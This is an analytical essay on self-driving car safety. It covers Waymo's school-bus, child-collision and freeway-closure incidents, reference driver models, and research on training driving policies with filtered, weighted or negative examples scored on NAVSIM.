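Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

A rough calculation makes the comparison with humans plausible. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that US drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. That is about 14 times per million miles, given that they drive about three trillion miles a year. At that rate, human drivers would do it about 28 times in the two million miles Waymo drives each week. Waymo's known incidents in Austin and Atlanta came to about two a week. The difference is large, though Waymo's true total may be higher, because the incidents come from only two school districts while the mileage covers every city where it operates.

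The absence of collisions is much weaker evidence. If each pass has a probability q of hitting someone, and the passes are independent, the chance of no collision in n passes is

P(no collision) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

By late January, the two districts had recorded 32 passes. The chance of no collision in 32 passes falls below 5% only if q is greater than about 9%, so the clean record cannot rule out even a one-in-20 risk of hitting a child on each pass, which nobody would accept. We can infer that the real risk is probably far lower from how the cars work rather than from the number of collisions, because, as Waymo pointed out in the recall notice, the cars were still using their sensors to check for pedestrians.

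NHTSA's objection was also about risk. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) quotes NHTSA officials as saying that breaking school bus laws may increase the risk of crashes and injuries. On this view, a rule about behaviour protects against crashes and injuries that are too rare to measure in time.

The stop arm also lets a seven-year-old cross without judging whether each driver has seen them. A car that passes because its sensors detect no child nearby makes that protection less reliable, even if the sensors are right.

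### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It was travelling at 17 mph alongside a queue of five cars facing the other way. The girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried across the road between that car and the SUV ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

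Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy depends on the square of the speed, so the actual collision had less than a fifth of the energy of the modelled one.

#### How a reference driver model times a response

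Waymo's comparison relies on a reference driver model. The company's established model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

Such a model first has to determine when the driver would react. In a laboratory, researchers can time the reaction from the moment a light comes on, but traffic often provides no such signal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains a solution proposed by Engström and colleagues, which is to time the reaction from when the driver first sees something that contradicts what they expected. Evidence that they need to act then builds up until they respond.

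In Santa Monica, an attentive driver might have expected the gap between the two cars to stay empty. The driver's response time would start when part of the girl came into view, and the driver would brake once her movement made it clear enough that she was crossing.

NIEON covers only the timing of the response. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* leaves out how hard the driver then brakes or swerves, so a simulated collision needs a further assumption about that. In a simple version, the car is travelling at speed v when a person appears at distance d. The driver responds after ρ seconds and brakes at a constant rate b. If the car cannot stop in time, it hits the person at speed

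v_c = √(v² − 2b(d − vρ)).

Small differences in response time have large effects on impact speed. Suppose the Waymo and the modelled human both braked at 8 m/s² from 17 mph. If the human started braking about a quarter of a second later, that delay alone would account for the difference between hitting the girl at 6 mph and at 14 mph.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD (Reference Driver). It uses the same framework, in which people drive to minimise surprise, and the company describes it as a more realistic benchmark for how a careful, competent human avoids collisions.

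#### The speed chosen beforehand

A model of this kind starts when the conflict begins, so the simulated human starts at the speed the car was already going. Here, that was 17 mph past a line of stopped cars near a school at drop-off time. The comparison does not test whether a careful driver would have been going slower.

The speeds that Waymo published imply that the car would not have hit the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph. Braking cut its speed from 17 mph to at most 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by at least 253 (17² − 6²). The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started below √253, or about 15.9 mph, before it reached her. A slower car would also have travelled less far before it began to brake, leaving it more room. The modelled human, starting at 15 mph, would also have hit her at a lower speed, no more than about 11.5 mph. These estimates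 assume that the girl appeared at the same distance ahead of the car.

The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 mph, only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. It may have been, but its speed at the crash does not prove this. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 30 feet by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s².

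NHTSA is looking at more than whether the car obeyed the speed limit. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact.

An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* points out that many human drivers speed in school zones, while Waymo's cars keep to the limit, and that a faster car would have hit the girl harder. This is a good reason to prefer the Waymo to a typical driver, but it does not answer NHTSA's question about caution. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had announced findings by 20 November 2026, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving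 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* mentioned both investigations.

### Testing the reference drivers

Reference driver models also affect which vehicles regulators approve. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide which crashes are preventable. If a model reacts too slowly, it will crash in situations a good driver could handle, and an automated vehicle's crashes in those situations may be wrongly judged unpreventable.

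In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 US volunteers in everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in from the next lane and the volunteer had to brake suddenly. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars from video, then simulated each event with each model driving in the volunteer's place.

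The first model, CCDM, does not respond to a neighbouring car until that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then has a delay of 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking begins. It brakes only if the time-to-collision is below two seconds, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds.

The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), replaces these fixed thresholds with a continuous scale of danger. It is designed to detect risk early and brake in proportion to it, so the vehicle can slow down gently before a situation becomes urgent.

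| Response compared with the human driver | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues conclude that CCDM does not perform like a competent and careful driver, and that FSM seems too careful, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

The evidence against CCDM is stronger, because it crashed three times in situations where ordinary volunteers avoided a collision. The sample favours the humans, since near-crashes by definition exclude collisions. But even before the researchers narrowed their selection, only three of the 685 events were crashes.

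The case against FSM is less convincing. A model that brakes earlier than someone who ended up in a near-crash may be doing what a careful driver should. The sample also leaves out drivers who saw the other car drifting over, slowed down early and never came close to a crash. To find out whether a model is too cautious, researchers would need to compare it with those drivers as well.

### Closed freeway lanes

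On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the Burlingame incident, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

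Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered places where people and equipment were working, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

Sataua contrasts the ban with Waymo's record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV's concern is compatible with that record, since closed lanes may be one of Koopman's risk hot spots. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its past record may not reflect how safe today's cars are.

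Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November. The first concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. Only the second, for junctions where an officer directs traffic, followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

### Judging the cases by the four definitions

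The driving in the Santa Monica case is harder to fault than passing a stopped school bus. Ranking these cases by injuries would still make Santa Monica the worst, because it is the only one in which a child was hurt.

| Case | Fewer crashes | Formal rules | Careful and competent driver | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars move off while a school bus has its stop arm out | No harm to count, and too few passes to measure the risk | Breaks traffic law, though a rule about safe distances alone might allow it | Fails, even if no child is near | Reject the pass, however smooth |
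| Remote assistant wrongly answers "No" | No harm to count | Breaks traffic law, because the car received false information | Fails, although the car first stopped correctly | Keep the stop, but reject the pass and those of the five human drivers |
| Child struck in Santa Monica | One minor injury, at a lower speed than Waymo's model predicts for an attentive human | Below the limit at the point of impact; speed in the 15 mph zone not established | Quick response, but investigators have yet to judge the approach | Keep the braking; a reviewer must decide whether the approach was too fast |
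| Cars enter closed freeway lanes | No harm to count | Breaks a rule to stay out of closed lanes | Fails, because workers may be in the lane | Reject, and add examples of drivers staying out of closures |

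## Does training on selected driving produce safe driving?

People who agree that passing a stopped school bus is unsafe can disagree about what to do with a recording of it. Some think the developer should delete the recording, because a policy that copies only good driving will drive well. Others think a policy also needs to learn from bad driving, either by training on examples marked as bad or by getting a score for its own plans.

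The argument for training on bad examples is that good ones don't show where driving becomes unsafe. If a driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, the recording doesn't show that 0.3 metres would have been too little. Simple imitation scores a plan only by its distance from the driver's path, so it treats a plan that passes 1.2 metres closer to the cyclist as no worse than one that passes 1.2 metres wider.

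A policy can copy a good driver quite closely and still fail. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a library of about 16,000 four-second trajectories for each training sample in the NAVSIM benchmark. They looked for trajectories that stayed within a metre of the recorded driver's path on average but scored zero, for example by crashing or leaving the road. Even after they dropped those closer than 0.3 metres, at least one remained for 85.8% of the training samples.

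### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Several of the studies below use NAVSIM, so their results depend on its definition of safe driving. In this open-loop test, a policy receives a recorded moment of real driving and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan, usually while the other traffic repeats what it did in the recording, and a program scores the result.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, give the formula for the first version of the benchmark:

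score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the total by 100:

- NC is for causing no collision;
- DAC is for staying on the drivable area;
- EP is for progress;
- TTC is for keeping the time-to-collision above a threshold;
- C is for comfort.

NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a zero on either makes the whole score zero. By this formula, a plan to stay parked on a clear road would score about 58 even with no credit for progress. A simple model given the car's own motion but no view of the road scores 65.6.

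The second version has two more multipliers, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping to the average, along with a comfort check on whether successive plans are consistent. Neither version has a term for obeying the speed limit, leaving room for cyclists or stopping for a school bus's stop arm.

Recorded human drives score 94.8 on the first version. They get full marks for collisions, staying on the road and time-to-collision, and 99.9 for comfort, but only 87.5 for progress, so they lose almost all their points for not getting far enough. The safety checks flagged almost no faults in about 12,000 test samples, though a driving examiner would probably have found some. A developer who used these checks to select good human driving from the test set would reject almost none of it.

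The human score on the second version is in doubt. Zhang and colleagues report 97.9, while Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report 90.3 in *PAD*. Zhang's team used a corrected version of the scoring program, which may explain some of the difference. But DiffusionDrive, a planner trained by imitation, scored almost the same in both papers (84.5 and 84.8). The policy Zhang and colleagues trained scored 93.3, so whether it beats human drivers depends on which human score is right.

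### Choosing better examples

#### Weighting difficult moments

In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) tested whether a policy learns more from recordings when it is trained on the difficult moments more often. He trained policies on more than 100,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset and tested them on 1,000 others in a closed-loop simulator. The baseline policy, trained on every moment equally often, crashed in 16.0% of the test scenes.

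The other policies each used one of three signs of difficulty: hand-written danger signals, such as abrupt braking or another vehicle on a converging path; disagreement among five simpler policies about what to do next; or how rarely drivers took the recorded action. Guillen-Perez applied each sign to single moments or to whole scenes.

| Sign of difficulty | Collision rate, weighting single moments | Collision rate, weighting whole scenes |
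|---|---|---|
| Hand-written danger signals | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement among simpler policies | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Rarity of the driver's action | 6.5% | 9.0% |

All six schemes helped. The best one also cut the red-light violation rate from 15.0% to 2.5%. With 1,000 test scenes, chance could explain the gap between 5.5% and 6.5%, but not the fall from 16.0% to either figure.

This is not evidence for pure imitation, however, because the policies also learned from a reward that penalized getting too close to others and moving near a red light's stop line. If a driver reacted badly in a difficult moment, the reward could lower the value the policy placed on that reaction. A policy that only copied drivers would have learned the mistake, and the extra weight would have made it learn the mistake more thoroughly.

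#### Learning from other people's cars

A car waiting at a red light records little driving of its own, but its sensors may capture other drivers turning or merging. Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, used such drivers as extra examples to imitate. They started with nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, and considered only vehicles that stayed in view and within 50 metres.

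They favoured vehicles that turned a lot. If hᵢ is the total change in vehicle i's heading, in radians, the chance of choosing it is

exp(hᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(hⱼ/τ),

where the sum covers all the candidates and τ controls how strongly turning counts. With τ at 0.5, a car making a 90° turn beats a car going straight about 96% of the time.

The test used 280 hard scenes in closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The scores, out of 100, combine collisions, time-to-collision, staying on the road, comfort and progress:

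| Recorded scenes used in training | No extra drivers | Extra drivers chosen at random | Extra drivers chosen for turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 60.3 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 77.4 |

With 1,000 scenes, the choice of drivers mattered a great deal, since data from randomly chosen drivers made the policy worse. With 10,000, randomly chosen drivers helped as much as the selected ones, so the benefit came from having more data. With 100,000, the selected drivers raised the collision sub-score from 91.2 to 93.8, a difference of about seven test scenes.

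A driver weaving between lanes also turns a lot, so this method could favour bad driving. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen drivers may be unsafe and leave filtering them out to future work.

#### Estimating the value of each demonstration

Xu and colleagues estimated how much each demonstration would help a particular policy. To supplement NAVSIM's real recordings, they had a pool of 208,413 synthetic demonstrations that rule-based planners drove in simulation.

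They first trained a policy on the real recordings and scored it on a separate set of calibration scenes. Let Aⱼ be how far above or below average the policy scored in scene j. Let gᵢⱼ be an estimate of how much a little extra weight on demonstration i would reduce the policy's imitation error in that scene. The value of the demonstration is

ψᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼgᵢⱼ.

A demonstration gains value when it brings the policy closer to the recorded driving in scenes where the policy already scores well, and loses value when it does so in scenes where the policy scores badly, because Aⱼ is negative there. A driving instructor, by contrast, would usually work on a learner's weak points.

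The estimates still predicted the effects of training fairly well. The researchers divided the pool into five groups by estimated value and retrained the policy with one group removed at a time. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, and removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.30. Five groups make a small test, but these changes were in the direction the estimates predicted.

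They then compared four training sets on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes:

| Training data | Overall score | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | Agreement between successive plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 84.8 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Plus the whole synthetic pool | 85.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| Plus a random quarter of the pool | 85.7 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 79.0 |
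| Plus the highest-valued quarter | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 87.9 |

Training on the highest-valued quarter of the pool clearly beat training on a random quarter, but the collision sub-score rose by only 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from steadier plans and from staying on the road. Despite the average gain, the policy did worse in 11.6% of test scenes than one trained on real recordings alone, compared with 32.2% for the policy trained on the whole pool.

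Xu and colleagues repeated the valuation for two other planners and got almost unrelated rankings. For each pair of planners, about 15% of the demonstrations in the top quarter for either were in the top quarter for both, compared with about 14% expected by chance. How carefully a driver stops at a crossing does not depend on which planner learns from it, so these values have little to do with the quality of the driving.

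#### When quality filters fail

In *CUPID*, a study of robot arms rather than cars, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared plausible measures of demonstration quality with their own method, which estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success at the task. In some settings, the quality measures did worse than choosing demonstrations at random, so the demonstrations that look best may not be the best ones to train on.

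In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. A policy trained on all the demonstrations tried to slide the bin every time and always failed. A filter that favoured consistent, predictable demonstrations didn't help, because picking up the bin involved more varied movements, which the filter rated as lower quality. The team's method kept more of those demonstrations, and the resulting policies succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

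In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the right way to pull depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the background colour usually matched the method, so the robot partly relied on the colour. Removing the examples that taught this raised its successes from 11 to 21 out of 25 trials. A car that learns to stop for traffic instead of for the stop sign makes the same kind of mistake.

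Quality measures did help in some tasks, such as tying a knot, where training on clumsy demonstrations produced clumsy movements. A driving filter that favours smooth, typical drives might also help on an empty motorway, but still discard a drive in which the driver swings wide to avoid an opening car door.

Agia and colleagues' method requires running the policy and recording whether it succeeds or fails. They used 25 trials per task on the real robots. A developer could collect crashes this way in a simulator, but not on public roads.

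#### Rare scenes and good conduct

The three driving studies select examples by difficulty, rarity, amount of turning or effect on a benchmark score. None selects them by how well the person drove, so none directly tests whether a policy learns safe habits from safe drivers.

Selecting difficult moments can increase the share of bad driving in the training data. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 recorded moments involve hard braking, and in 30 of those the driver looked up too late. These late reactions make up 0.3% of the data. If the developer gives hard braking 20 times the normal weight, their share rises to about 5%. Filtering out bad driving before adding the weights would avoid this.

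Researchers could test this directly by training the same planner twice, on equal numbers of segments from the same kinds of scene. One training set would include drives from all drivers, and the other would include only drives that passed a conduct check. The scenes would have to match because the filter might otherwise favour easy roads. Graders would then mark closed-loop drives without knowing which policy produced them. If filtering reduced the share of failed drives from 5% to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 test drives per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

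### Showing a policy what to avoid

#### A worked pair of trajectories

Suppose the car ahead stops suddenly. The recorded driver brakes and stops after 20 metres, with 1.5 metres to spare. Plan A would stop after 18 metres, while Plan B would need 22 metres and hit the car. Both stopping points are two metres from the driver's, so a simple distance measure gives both plans the same error. Shang and colleagues use a similar braking example to explain why imitation alone can be unsafe.

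Preference training adds the information that A is better than B. In Direct Preference Optimization, a method first used with language models, the loss for this pair is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]),

where π₀ is the policy before this stage, π is the policy in training, β is a constant that Shang and colleagues set to 0.1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the policy initially gives A a probability of 20% and B 30%, so it would follow B. Because π equals π₀ at the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training raises A to 40% and lowers B to 3%, the policy would follow A instead. A's probability has doubled and B's has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, so the difference between the logarithms is log 20, or about 3.0, and the loss falls to 0.555.

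The loss would fall by the same amount if A dropped to 10% and B to 0.75%. The policy would then avoid B but might follow a third plan that nobody had compared with A or B. To limit such side effects, Shang and colleagues kept training on their earlier objective alongside this loss.

#### What preference training added

Shang and colleagues trained a planner that chooses from 8,192 trajectories, made by grouping recorded human drives. In the first stage, the planner learned to favour plans that resembled the human's and scored well on NAVSIM. In the second stage, it learned from pairs of plans, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen plan was the best by the combined measure, and the rejected plan was the one closest to the human's path among those that scored below 0.3. The preferences came from the benchmark's formula and the recorded drive, not from people comparing plans.

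| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 |
| Scores only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 |
| Imitation and scores | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| Imitation, scores and preference pairs | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

Preference pairs improved the overall score and the collision sub-score. Choosing rejected plans that looked human worked better than rejecting the worst plan, which gave an overall score of 89.3.

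The planner trained on scores alone beat the one trained by imitation by 4.7 points overall because it stayed on the road more often and made more progress. But its shortfall on the collision check was about twice as large, at 4.7 points compared with 2.4, so choosing by total score alone would have selected the planner that caused more collisions.

Shang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test on Bench2Drive. Their full planner completed 30.62% of the 220 routes successfully, compared with 30.00% for an older planner called TCP, a difference of about one route. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

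#### Keeping away from near misses

Zhang and colleagues used the failed trajectories from their search as examples of what to avoid. If a bad trajectory is a metres from the human's path and the policy's plan is d metres from the bad one, the penalty is

max(0, 0.9a − d).

When a bad trajectory is 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty applies only if the plan comes within 0.72 metres of the bad trajectory, so a plan that matches the human's receives no penalty. The policy also learned to rank the human's trajectory above the bad ones for the current scene.

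On NAVSIM's hard test, which adds computer-generated follow-up scenes, the score was 37.7 before this training. The same amount of extra training raised it to 38.2 without bad examples and to 40.4 with them, so the bad examples added about 2.2 points. But the benchmark has no separate tuning set, so the researchers compared settings on the test itself, and the other settings they tried scored between 39.0 and 39.8.

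These bad examples mainly helped the policy stay on the road. That sub-score rose from 88.7 to 94.4 on the initial hard scenes, while the collision sub-score fell slightly, from 96.8 to 96.6.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic scenes. The scores combine route completion with safety and comfort. DriveWAM is the same kind of model trained without the bad examples, and UniAD is an older planner trained by imitation.

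| Difficulty | DriveWAM | With bad examples | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 | 48.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 | 29.5 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 | 28.9 |

The policy trained with bad examples has the best overall score, but only because of the easy scenes. It did slightly worse than DriveWAM at the other three levels, and much worse than UniAD in medium and hard scenes. The overall scores for DriveWAM and this policy are plain averages of the four levels, although *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists only 49 easy scenes out of 345. Counting every scene equally would give about 22 for DriveWAM, 23.5 for the policy trained with bad examples and 28 for UniAD.

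#### Training on crashes

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on scenes in which another vehicle is about to hit the car. Recordings of such scenes are scarce, so they generated 53,510 from written descriptions. They kept 1,902 in which the vehicles followed their lanes, a collision occurred and at least one available trajectory would have avoided it.

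These scenes contained no successful escape for the planner to copy, so the researchers dropped imitation and trained the planner to predict a simulator's score for every trajectory on its list. Their method, SafeFusion, used about one batch of crash scenes for every ten of ordinary driving.

On 200 crash scenes held back for testing, the planner's score rose from 0.266 to 0.415, the 56% improvement that the paper reports. Dropping imitation alone raised the score to 0.336, and then adding crash scenes to the training data raised it by about another 24%. The planner's score on ordinary driving hardly changed, going from 0.831 to 0.832.

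Even after this training, the collision sub-score was only 0.625, so the planner still failed in a large share of the scenes. The test scenes also came from the same generator as the training scenes. Wang and colleagues also tested the planner on real recorded scenes in which the original version had failed, and the score there rose from 0.264 to 0.400. But almost any different planner will look better on scenes chosen because the original failed in them. A fairer test would use hard scenes chosen without reference to either planner.

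#### Training without demonstrations

Li and colleagues went furthest in replacing examples with scores. Their planner, ZTRS, sees real camera images but never learns what the human driver did next. For each scene, a program scores all 16,384 trajectories on a fixed list, using most of the checks in NAVSIM's second version. Training then changes the policy in the direction

g = Σ Ψ(s, a)∇π(a|s),

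where the sum covers every trajectory a on the list, π(a|s) is its probability in scene s, and Ψ(s, a) is its score compared with the average. Training thus makes high-scoring trajectories more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because it considers the whole list each time, the policy doesn't have to find good trajectories by luck.

On NAVSIM's hard test, ZTRS scored 2.8 to 3.8 points higher than a strong planner trained partly on human drives, depending on the image network. Li and colleagues also report that it did better than imitation-based planners in HUGSIM's closed-loop test. These results are good evidence that a planner can perform well on these measures without learning from the human's choice in each scene.

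The result does not show that a planner can do without human driving. The 16,384 trajectories came from grouping recorded nuPlan drives, so human drivers determined which manoeuvres the formula could choose from. If those drivers rarely braked very hard, the list may contain few emergency stops.

### When the driver and the score disagree

A recorded driver might pass a double-parked van by using the oncoming lane and stay there long enough to fail NAVSIM's driving-direction check. Because the total score is multiplied by the result of that check, the driver would score zero, while a plan to wait behind the van would score well above zero. To handle such cases, NAVSIM's second version waives a penalty if the human driver also incurred it.

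The waiver allows sensible exceptions but also excuses bad habits. If the recorded driver ran a red light, a policy can run it without losing points. The waiver also covers failures unrelated to the driver's reason for breaking the rule. If the driver put two wheels on the verge to let an ambulance past, a plan that leaves the road on the other side loses no points either. The software fault found by Wei and colleagues inflated scores through this waiver.

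The scoring has no matching adjustment for a driver who is more careful than the checks require. Suppose full marks for progress require covering 40 metres in four seconds. A driver slows down beside a parked van in case a child runs out, but nobody appears, and the car covers 35 metres. On the first version's formula, this driver scores 94.8, while a plan that passes the van without slowing scores 100. The waiver would not help, because the driver failed no check.

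Training on such a score teaches a policy to hurry past the van. This may partly explain why the planner that Shang and colleagues trained on scores alone made more progress and caused more collisions, although they did not test this explanation.

Combining the score with imitation helps, but somebody has to decide how much each counts. In the first stage of DriveDPO, the target probability of a plan is proportional to

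similarity^0.1 × score.

A plan that scores 1.0 can carry as much weight as one that scores 0.8, even if it is only a tenth as similar to the human's. If the human's own trajectory scores zero, the target excludes it. So if the formula's scores conflicted with the human's driving around the double-parked van, the target would always follow the formula.

Li and colleagues used the waiver in testing but not in training, so their planner could learn to wait behind the van even though overtaking it would be allowed in the test. That choice is cautious, but it means the same manoeuvre is judged by different standards in training and testing.

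A developer could instead review the recording whenever the driver and the formula disagree. The score needs another term if the driver slowed for a hidden danger, but the recording should be removed from the good examples if the driver ran a red light. This would take people's time, but only for those scenes.

### What a higher score can show about real roads

NAVSIM's ordinary test contains about 12,000 four-second samples, or a little over 13 hours of driving. If a policy planned them all without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as one in 4,000 plans, by the same reasoning used for fleets with no deaths. At an average of 20 mph, that is about one collision every 90 miles. The calculation is rough, because the test scenes are harder than average and a real car revises its plan many times a second. But it shows that even a perfect collision score would be far too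 little evidence for a claim about safety on the road.

The benchmark is better suited to comparing two ways of training the same planner. If the only change is the addition of bad examples and the score rises, the examples probably caused the rise. But for DriveDPO and ZTRS, the score was also largely the training target, so a higher score shows that the training worked as designed. An improvement on a measure not used in training would be better evidence that the car drives more safely.

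Testing a filter by its effect on real crashes would take a very long time. Suppose a company with Waymo's injury crash rate trained two versions of its software that differed only in the filter. If the filter prevented a fifth of injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's whole driverless fleet had driven about half that distance by June 2026.

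Counting a particular behaviour takes much less driving. Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault this way, without waiting for an injury. A developer who removed rolling stops from the training data could count full stops before and after, first in simulation and then on the road. Because a large fleet passes thousands of stop signs a day, the developer would know within days whether the filter had changed the driving. Estimating how many injuries the change prevents would still require evidence that rolling stops lead to crashes.
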